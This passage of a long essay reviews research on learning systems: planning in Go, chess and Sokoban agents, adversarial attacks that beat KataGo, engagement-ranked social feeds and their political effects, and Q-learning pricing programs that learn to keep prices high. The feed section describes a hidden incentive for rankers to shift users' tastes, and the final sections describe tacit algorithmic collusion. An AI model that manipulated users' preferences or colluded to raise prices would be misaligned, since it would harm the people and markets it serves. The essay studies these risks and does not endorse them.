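Here z is the actual result, 1 or −1, so the first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. The second term penalises the network for giving low probabilities (p) to the moves that the search preferred (π). The last term keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, small, so that the network doesn't fit old games too closely. DeepMind (2017) describes the program as its own teacher. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better examples to copy.

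The term (z − v)² contains the same gap between expected and actual reward that drives the pigeon's learning, but the pigeon has nothing like π. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to choose moves mostly by copying a planner's output.

AlphaGo Zero started from random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and entered it in a tournament twice, once with its search and once without. Without search, it played whichever move the network gave the highest probability.

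| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points higher should win about 75% of games. By the same formula, the network alone should win more than a third of its games against AlphaGo Fan. Against the same network with search, it should win about one game in 200,000, although that prediction is too extreme to check. Without search, the network could therefore rival a program that had beaten a human champion, but it needed search to outperform all other players.

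AlphaGo Zero outperformed everybody at Go, but winning gave it no resources that it could use to gain more. DeepMind chose the game, supplied the processors and decided when the training would stop, and would have done so no matter how many games the program won.

### Grandmaster chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) set out to test how well a network could imitate a searching chess engine without searching during play, whereas AlphaGo Zero's standalone network was a by-product. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one after another.

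Ruoss and colleagues then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict Stockfish's estimates. They divided winning chances from 0 to 100% into 128 bins, and the network learned to give a probability for each bin. To choose a move, the program calculates the expected winning chance for each legal move and plays the move with the highest. This expected chance loosely resembles the pigeon's V, except that the network learned it from an engine that had looked ahead. "Amortized planning" is a good name for this method, because Stockfish did the planning in advance.

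The network can't have succeeded by memorising positions, because almost every chess game soon reaches a position that no one has played before. Only 1.33% of the positions in the main puzzle test had appeared in training. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, still solved 95.4% of the 10,000 puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. It also earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

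The network did much worse against other programs than against people, with a Lichess rating of 2,299 against bots. In a separate tournament between programs, it finished 559 Elo points behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, running a modest search. By the Elo formula, a player that far behind should score about 4% of the points. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between the two Lichess ratings. People tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network more chances to go wrong. Few people on the site play bots, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. A strong human player who studied the network's games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people do.

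Some of the network's weaknesses follow from how it works. Its input is the current board without the earlier moves, so it can't detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. It can also fail to finish off a beaten opponent. When several moves fall into the top bin, its scores don't separate a mate in three from a mate in five. It keeps no record of which mate it had started on, so it may switch between them from turn to turn, and it has sometimes drawn or even lost games that it had practically won.

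Ruoss and colleagues patched both problems. Their program checks whether a move would trigger the repetition rule, and if so treats it as a draw. When the five best moves all score above 99%, it checks them with Stockfish and plays the one Stockfish rates highest. The program therefore earned its grandmaster rating with access to an engine that searches ahead, which it could use to finish games it was already winning. This help probably accounts for little of its strength, since the program first had to reach those positions, but it couldn't stick to a plan unaided.

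A program can outplay nearly every human without searching when it moves. The best programs still search, though, and this one learned from Stockfish, which plans ahead. The program's makers don't expect it to surpass Stockfish by much. The result supports the blogger less than it seems to, because a pigeon has no planner to learn from.

### Look-ahead inside a trained network

A program that plays "without search" may still use a network that has learned to look ahead by itself. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this possibility in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They removed Leela's search and studied the network that proposes moves, which still has a Lichess rating of over 2,600.

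In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. A player might find the sacrifice without looking ahead, because knights often do well on such squares, or by foreseeing the rook's checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, which makes the idea testable. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, for instance one with a piece removed, where the winning move no longer worked so well. They then reran the original puzzle with one square's numbers replaced by those from the altered copy. If the network's answer changed a lot, the network must have been using what it had stored on that square.

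Overwriting the square where the player's *next* move would land, about two-thirds of the way through the calculation, had the same average effect as cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Even the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, excluding the square of the immediate move and the square the researchers had altered, had an effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

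They also found a connection that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. Setting this single number, one of about 1.5 million of its kind, to zero did damage equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple classifier to read the player's next move from the network's internal numbers before the network had played the first one. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of classifier trained on a network with random numbers.

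This is good evidence of look-ahead, but only in positions chosen to need it. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. They followed only the best line of play, so they couldn't say whether the network compares alternatives, which planning requires. Cruz (2025) has since reported, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, that the network considers several sequences and handles information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

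A chess network can look ahead and still choose its move on other grounds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's tests on puzzles whose solutions a chess network "forgets", to find out whether its look-ahead failed or worked but was overridden. The paper concludes that preferences learned in training can override it. A single network can therefore plan ahead but sometimes choose moves by habit instead.

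### A planner that nobody designed

Leela's network learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's search, so it may look ahead only because it copied a planner. The puzzle game Sokoban provides a cleaner test. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a program that had learned Sokoban by reinforcement, without a planner to imitate. They call it model-free because its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game works and no search procedure. Their definition of planning requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them, and they looked for each of these in turn.

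They first trained simple classifiers to predict two things from the agent's internal numbers for each square: the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The classifiers did far better with these numbers than with the board alone. When drawn as arrows on the grid, their predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the agent had made the moves.

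As the agent calculated, the routes also grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. In some levels, the agent dropped an attractive route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before starting, which gave it 15 extra rounds of calculation, the readings predicted its later actions more and more accurately. The evidence that the agent *evaluates* its plans is the weakest part of the case, because it comes mainly from examples like the blocked route.

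The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed the agent's internal numbers. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. For squares on the short route, they added the pattern for "I will never step here" to those numbers. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the appropriate direction. The agent then took the long route and still solved the level in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on which of its three layers they altered. A similar change made it push a box the long way in 56 to 81% of cases. Adding random patterns of about the same size worked in 28 to 34% of levels for the agent's own route and 4 to 32% for the box.

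During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once these internal plans had formed, and by then it was solving levels with a method that nobody had programmed into it.

Bush's agent learned to plan by trial and error, which shows that trial and error can produce more than a table of past payoffs. The result also undermines the blogger's picture of AI as "primitive associative loops", because "model-free" described the agent's design and not what it had learned. However, Sokoban is a tiny game with fixed rules, and the agent's internal layout matched the grid square for square. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a more general environment.

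### How a bad player beats a superhuman one

KataGo is a free Go program that combines a network with search, much as AlphaGo Zero does, and many professionals practice against it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents solely to beat it. KataGo loses to such an opponent, even though a human beginner can beat that same opponent. This suggests that a program can have plenty of planning and practice without understanding Go.

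Wang's attackers learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo, rather than by playing themselves as Go programs ordinarily do, and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. With 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, one attacker learned to trick KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result, and trained a new attacker.

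The new attacker took about 14% as much training as KataGo and found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only a move before the capture.

KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but it still lost most games. The attacker won all 1,048 games against a version with the pass fix and no search. Against the original KataGo, it won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, which is enough to beat any human. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. The search depends on the network's evaluations, so if the network rates a ring of stones as safe when it can be captured, most of the lines the search examines will look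 safe too. The search finds the threat only when it happens to follow a line as far as the capture.

The attacker could beat KataGo but couldn't play Go well, and it lost to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

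KataGo plans, but it doesn't reason in the sense of using steps that also work on unfamiliar problems. An amateur who understands why surrounded stones die can apply the idea to a ring of stones. KataGo had played far more Go than any amateur, and apparently had learned judgments about groups of stones that work for the shapes that appear when it plays itself. Those judgments were enough to make it better than every human under normal conditions, which counts against the view that outperforming humans requires reasoning.

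### Repairs that did not hold

To train KataGo against the ring attack, its developers began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, one version had beaten the original attacker in all 50 test games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the retrained KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move.

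Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to settle whether any natural defence would work, and tested three.

- **More practice positions.** By May 2024 KataGo had trained on many more of them. A new attacker still beat it in 56% of games at 65,536 positions a move. Another attacker, which beat the December 2023 version, used an entirely different trick: it got KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position prevented it from recapturing.
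- **An arms race.** Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. With a reasonable amount of search, the final version usually beat every attacker it had practised against. A newly trained attacker, with under 5% of the final version's computing power, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions a move.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network processes the board in small overlapping patches, which might make it bad at seeing a whole ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program on a vision transformer, which doesn't have that restriction. Ring attacks beat it too.

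The researchers suspect that self-play left the programs vulnerable to the ring attack. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would bring about. People can explain the ring attack to a novice in a few sentences, and the novice can then defend against all the variants. The programs had to learn each variant more or less separately, much as Wasserman's pigeons had to unlearn their old categories one error at a time.

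Blind spots like this one might not stop a machine from dominating, because they can be hard to find. KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals played it constantly, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Their attacking program found it by playing a copy of KataGo that never changed, and it could lose as often as it needed to without harm. It's much less clear that people would find such a weakness in time against a system that kept changing, or in a contest where their first loss would be final.

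## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

The programs that rank social media feeds, usually called rankers, order posts for billions of people, whereas KataGo affects only the people who choose to play it. For many of those billions, the posts include the news. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which a quarter of American adults called social media their main news source. Yet a ranker has a much narrower task than a Go program. It predicts how one person will react to one post, which it can do without modeling society or judging what people should read. Of the systems already in wide use, rankers may be the closest to the blogger's primitive learner that grew powerful because people gave it resources.

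### From predictions to a feed

A ranker starts with a pool of posts that a user could see. For each post it estimates the chance of each possible reaction, such as a like or a reply, from records of how this user and others have reacted before. The company gives every kind of reaction a weight. The ranker multiplies each chance (p) by its weight (w), adds the results and sorts the posts by the total:

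score = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₙwₙ

Suppose a ranker has to order a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's angry post about a politician. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Reaction | Weight | Chance for the photo | Chance for the angry remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Reply | 10 | 1% | 4% |
| Pause of two minutes | 2 | 2% | 6% |

The photo scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.34. The remark scores 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.57 and goes first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. If the company cuts the weight on replies from 10 to 1, the photo scores 0.25 and the remark 0.21, so the photo goes first even though the predictions haven't changed. The company decides what the feed favors by choosing the weights, since the ranker only estimates how likely the user is to respond in each way.

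The ranker learns by correcting its errors, much as the pigeon does. Strictly speaking, it also plans, since it compares the predicted consequences of showing different posts, but the only consequence it predicts is one user's next reaction. The score doesn't depend on whether a post is true, or on what happens to a country where millions of people read posts like it.

### What newer rankers do differently

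Early feeds showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first, so what users saw depended almost entirely on whom they followed. Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016. By 2023, when the company had become X, its "For you" feed also included posts from accounts the user had never followed. Gauthier and colleagues found that the average post in that feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

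The signals have changed as well. Rankers can now learn from how long someone views a post, even if that person never follows anyone or presses anything. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. It also cites a 2021 report that TikTok's ranker predicted how long people would watch. TikTok still relies on this signal. In November 2026 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, complained that the app gives viewing time priority over users' requests to see less of something, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*.

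### How a ranker could change people's tastes

A ranker can improve its results by predicting people better, or by showing them things that make them easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) describes the second method. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a program's own output causes in the population it makes predictions about. The paper calls the incentive to cause this shift hidden while the learner doesn't act on it. A change in the training procedure can reveal the incentive, and the learner may then start changing people even though nobody asked it to.

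Another invented example shows how this could happen. A user sees 100 posts a week. A varied selection gets 10 clicks every week. A selection full of one conspiracy theory gets 8 clicks in the first week, then half a click more each week as the user acquires a taste for it. A ranker that learns only from the next click will choose the varied selection and never show the conspiracy theory for long enough for its clicks to rise. Over twelve weeks, though, the varied selection gets 120 clicks and the conspiracy theory gets 129. If a program trained by reinforcement learning on twelve-week totals happens to try the conspiracy theory for long enough, it will learn to choose it, without needing a concept of taste or a forecast that tastes will change.

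The company could get the same result with a ranker that optimizes only for the next click. Milli and colleagues note that platforms test versions of their rankers against one another and keep those that retain the most users. If one version happens to cultivate a taste in users, it will tend to win a test that runs for months. The engineers who select it may not know why it won.

Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to catch changes in users' preferences before a ranker goes live. Their method learns how preferences develop, estimates how a proposed ranker would alter them, and penalises the ranker for moving them outside a range its designers consider safe. They tested it on short-sighted rankers and on rankers trained with reinforcement learning for long-term engagement. The penalty kept preferences significantly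 closer to the safe range.

All of these results come from simulated users. Researchers can look up a simulated user's preferences, but real platforms record only behaviour, and Carroll and colleagues say that there is no ground truth for human preferences. They hope that the method will work on real data. The simulations make a good case that a ranker could learn to change tastes, but they don't show that any company's ranker has done so. Some evidence from real platforms points the other way. Research on YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had suspected that recommendations led them there step by step.

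### What Twitter's ranker selected

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 to find out what ranking adds to a user's own choices. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets in mixed order.

Tweets chosen by the ranker expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet chosen by the ranker would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The ranker's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard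 deviations, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08.

The participants didn't prefer the political tweets the ranker selected. Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets people said they valued most, and it contained less anger and hostility, though possibly more of what its readers already believed. So a ranker can predict reactions accurately and still fail to select what people want. However, the audit measured how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, so it can't show whether their opinions had changed a month later.

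### Switching the ranking off

Replacing ranked feeds with chronological ones had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes in an experiment during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta made the change for a large group of Facebook and Instagram users, and Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023. As Gauthier and colleagues summarise them, the change substantially altered the political content that people saw, and they engaged less with the platforms. Related experiments on Meta's platforms changed how much people saw from like-minded sources and how much political news reached them, and also found no effect on attitudes.

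These null results are hard to dismiss, because the treatment did change what people saw. Meta's involvement made some critics suspicious, but Gauthier and colleagues got the same result on X without the company's help. They paid 4,965 active American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, randomly assigned, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among the 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed beforehand, moving to the chronological feed shifted a combined index of political attitudes by 0.017 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The move also had no measurable effect on their views on the war in Ukraine or the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, their partisanship, or their *affective polarization*, which is hostility towards the other party and its supporters. Even engagement fell by only 0.055 standard deviations,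 too little to rule out chance.

### Switching it on

The same experiment included 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed. Among them, switching to the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved the index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take a person from the middle of a bell curve to about the 55th percentile. The share who considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable was 25.2% on the ranked feed and 19.6% on the chronological one. Partisanship and affective polarization again did not change.

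Switching the ranker on had an effect but switching it off did not, and Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from whom people follow. The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists, and people new to it began following more accounts of conservative activists. Someone who follows an account keeps seeing its posts on the chronological feed. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranker had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. If this explanation is right, the studies on Meta's platforms may have come too late to detect the effect, since their participants had already used a ranked feed for years.

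This finding has limits, though, because the two groups had chosen their original feeds themselves. The ranked feed was X's default, so the 24% on the chronological feed had deliberately switched to it, and they may react differently for reasons that nobody measured. The effect also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats. And the conservative tilt needn't come from predicting engagement, because a platform's owner can adjust the ranker to suit his politics. Gauthier and colleagues point out that an earlier study found a similar tilt in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company, which makes such adjustments less likely to be the whole explanation.

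### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching a ranker on or off changes thousands of things at once, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, changed only how hostile political posts were ranked. Their browser extension intercepted the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign, and a language model scored the political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension left the feeds unchanged for the first three. *Science* published the paper in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

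In one half of the experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, who then saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. According to the 2024 draft, the treated group ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other half, with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts, and the treated group ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The margins of error are wide, and the first effect could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The treatment lasted only a week, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts. Anger while scrolling fell by about five points on a 100-point scale when hostile posts were pushed down and rose by about five when they were added, but the survey after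 the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions.

The extension had no statistically significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how much they liked and reposted. Piccardi and colleagues say a larger study might find a difference, though probably a small one. Platforms might therefore be able to greatly reduce how much hostile material they show without losing much business. If so, competition doesn't force them to show as much as they do.

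Together, the experiments suggest that ranked feeds have a small effect on opinion over a few weeks. They can't measure the effect of a whole country using ranked feeds for a decade. People who never open the app may still hear what its users believe, and politicians and newspapers may adapt to what ranks highly. Comparing individuals would miss most of these effects because the control group is exposed to them too.

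### What rankers have taken over

Ranked feeds hold attention better than chronological ones. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the ranked version, and in the X experiment, engagement rose when people switched to it. Ranked feeds have also displaced chronological ones within the platforms, and three quarters of the participants in the X experiment were already using the ranked feed. Newspapers and broadcasters are affected too. Their posts made up 26.7% of the chronological feeds on X but only 11.3% of the ranked ones, so a journalist who wants readers there depends on a program that favours other material.

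The ranker reached this position without understanding politics or planning to influence it, as one would expect from the blogger's argument. But companies built it, made it the default and supplied the computers, because attention earns them money, and users supplied the data. The ranker would have lost its position if the company had gone back to sorting by date.

### Taking the influence back

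A company can change its ranker whenever it likes, so a better test of lasting control is whether anyone else can force it to. Several events in 2026 provide evidence on this.

In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Her lawyers blamed infinite scrolling and algorithmic recommendations, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). Because they attacked the design of the apps rather than other users' posts, the companies couldn't use Section 230 as a defence. This American law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Both companies are appealing, according to Computer Weekly's *What an LA County Court case means for the future*. In August an appeals court rejected the same defence and let more than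 3,000 similar lawsuits go ahead, according to Mion (2026), in *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits*. These cases concern whole apps, so a verdict doesn't show how much harm the jury attributed to ranking.

Meta settled with more than 50 state and territorial attorneys general on 26 August, eight days after their trial began. Under the terms that Meta (2026) announced, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift. They can choose a feed without personalised ranking, and parents can require it. Most of the terms last ten years, and an independent auditor will check compliance annually for the first five. Teenagers will still get the ranked feed unless they or a parent choose otherwise, so the change to the feed is milder than the fundamental change described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative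 $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of its roughly $18 billion settlement only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. Meta's reason is that teenagers who run into a restriction on one app move to another. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, could find no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok then made a similar bargain with Alabama, which received $116.2 million and will get another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. The blogger was roughly right about when restraint would come, but hadn't expected courts and attorneys general to be the ones who made recklessness expensive.

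California has gone further by legislating about ranking directly. In August a judge refused to block an earlier state law on personalised feeds for minors, SB 976, and described such feeds as a "mirror" of users' own interests rather than free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The comparison suits a program that expresses no views of its own, but it fits the experiments less well. Twitter's users didn't prefer the political tweets that its ranker chose for them, and some of X's users began following different people because of what its ranker showed them.

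A newer law, AB 1709, bars platforms from giving under-16s any feed that selects or orders posts using information about the user or the user's device. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court stops it. Google, Meta and TikTok sued on 4 November, arguing that the law violates free speech and overrides parents' choices. No court had ruled by 6 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*.

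These American measures protect minors and barely change adults' feeds, but the European Commission's case against TikTok could affect all users. In February 2026 the Commission objected to the app's infinite scroll in preliminary findings that TikTok called "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). On 6 November it accused TikTok of using a ranking system that drew people who had watched videos about sadness or body image into "rabbit holes" of similar material. Officials believed that no regulator anywhere had taken such action against an engagement-based recommender before (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

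The Commission suggests that TikTok could change its ranking formula by no longer using viewing time as a signal and giving more weight to what users say they want, much like the third feed in the Twitter audit. The findings are preliminary, and TikTok rejects them as inaccurate. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Rankers have therefore not achieved lasting control. People outside the companies can force changes to a feed, though it has taken them years (the states filed their case against Meta in 2023). Undoing a feed's effects is harder than changing the feed. The X experiment suggests that people keep following accounts they found through a ranker after it is switched off, so a regulator who switched one off would still leave its users reading many of the same people. Leaving a platform may do more. In a 2018 experiment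 cited by Gauthier and colleagues, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized, and nobody has obtained that result by switching off only the ranking.

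## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Feed rankers make money indirectly, by holding attention that their owners sell to advertisers, but engineers can train a pricing program directly on profit. Profit is then both the reward that shapes the program and the company's reason for running it, so the two kinds of incentive that *The Bitter Lesson of Mental Kudzu* treats as one really are the same in this case. Economists can also put such programs in a simulated market and inspect everything they have learned, which nobody can do with a social network.

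The worry is that competing programs could learn to keep prices high together without being told to and without exchanging messages. The best-known test of this is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020).

### A table of past profits

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a model-free method that dates from 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it could charge. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of how much profit will eventually follow from charging that price in that situation. After each round the program corrects the one cell it has just used:

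Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + δ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price charged, r is the profit earned, and s′ is the situation that results. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in the new situation's row. The discount factor δ, which was 0.95 in the main experiment, makes later profits count for less. Without the max Q(s′, a′) term, this would be the pigeon's rule. The term passes the value of one step back to the step before, much as a lever gains value when it lights a lamp that precedes grain.

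Because of this, the table can give a price cut a lower value than a high price, even though it contains no prediction of how a rival will respond. Suppose two firms each earn 28 a round at a high price. Keeping that price forever is worth 28/(1 − 0.95) = 560. If one firm undercuts the other, it earns 36 once, but then the rival cuts its price too, and both earn 20 for four rounds before prices recover. From the round after the cut, the firm's future profits are worth about 530, so undercutting is worth 36 + 0.95 × 530, or about 540. Suppose α is 0.15 and the program's cell for undercutting still holds 580 from a time when the rival didn't respond to cuts. Five more tries bring the cell below 560, and the program stops undercutting. If δ were zero, the program would compare only 36 with 28 and keep undercutting.

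The program can't learn any of this unless it tries prices that look bad, so it picks some prices at random. In the main experiment, it picked at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds, but less than 2% of the time after a million.

### What the programs did

The simulated market has two firms that sell similar products at the same cost. In each round, both firms choose one of 15 prices, and each program receives only the two prices from the round before and its own profit. There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so each program's table has 3,375 cells, one for each price it could choose after each pair. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the experiment. They considered a session finished when the price with the highest estimated value after each pair had not changed for either program in 100,000 rounds.

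They measured the result by how far profits had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (observed − competitive) / (monopoly − competitive)

Competitive profit is what the firms earn when neither could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price, and monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set both prices. If competitive profit is 20, monopoly profit is 30 and the firms earn 28, the profit gain is (28 − 20)/(30 − 20) = 0.8. In the experiment, monopoly profit is also about 50% higher than competitive profit.

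The average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning rate and experimentation the researchers tried. They then varied the market, starting from one representative case.

| Version of the market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's costs a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Large random swings in demand | 70% |
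| A firm that enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Programs that care little about the future (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

The last row matters most for the interpretation. A firm that ignores the future has no reason to fear retaliation, so in theory it should price competitively, and these programs nearly did. (The restriction to 15 prices could by itself produce a gain of about 12%.)

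Economists count high prices as collusion only if a scheme punishes firms for cutting prices, making cuts unprofitable. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then forced one to undercut its rival for a single round. The rival cut its own price in the next round. When both had settled at 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54, more or less regardless of the size of the first cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the first cut lost money for the program that made it.

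That looks like a cartel defending itself, and Calvano and colleagues interpreted it that way. They also noticed that after a small price cut, both prices fell further before recovering. They thought this would be odd if the system were just drifting back to its resting point.

### Eight years of practice

In one typical configuration, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how the algorithm works and found "no immediate reason for alarm." In the *Management Science* version, they argue that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales too long to matter to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, profit a hundred rounds away is worth 0.6% as much as profit today, so a firm with those preferences wouldn't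 wait a thousand rounds for a cartel, let alone 850,000.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms could train the programs on their own computers, where a session takes seconds. But a program trained that way would then face a rival it had not trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that is still tens of thousands of rounds of setting real prices.

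The result also depends on conditions that wouldn't hold in a real market. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021), firms took turns setting prices, and their programs learned to collude when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices, the programs increasingly fell into price cycles, although prices stayed above the competitive level. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also points out that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

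### High prices without threats

A deeper objection is that the programs may simply have learned badly. In 2008, two computer scientists found that Q-learning firms restricted their output even when they had no memory and so couldn't have punished anyone. Economists later showed that short-sighted programs end up at competitive prices if, after each round, they learn what the prices they didn't choose would have earned. On this view, high prices come from gaps in a program's experience. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes another possible cause, "spontaneous coupling", in which the programs' estimates become statistically linked and keep prices high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows theoretically that Q-learning can lock in high prices with or without punishment.

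Calvano's team replied in a second paper, *Algorithmic Collusion*. They attributed the difference to how programs explore, and reaffirmed that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

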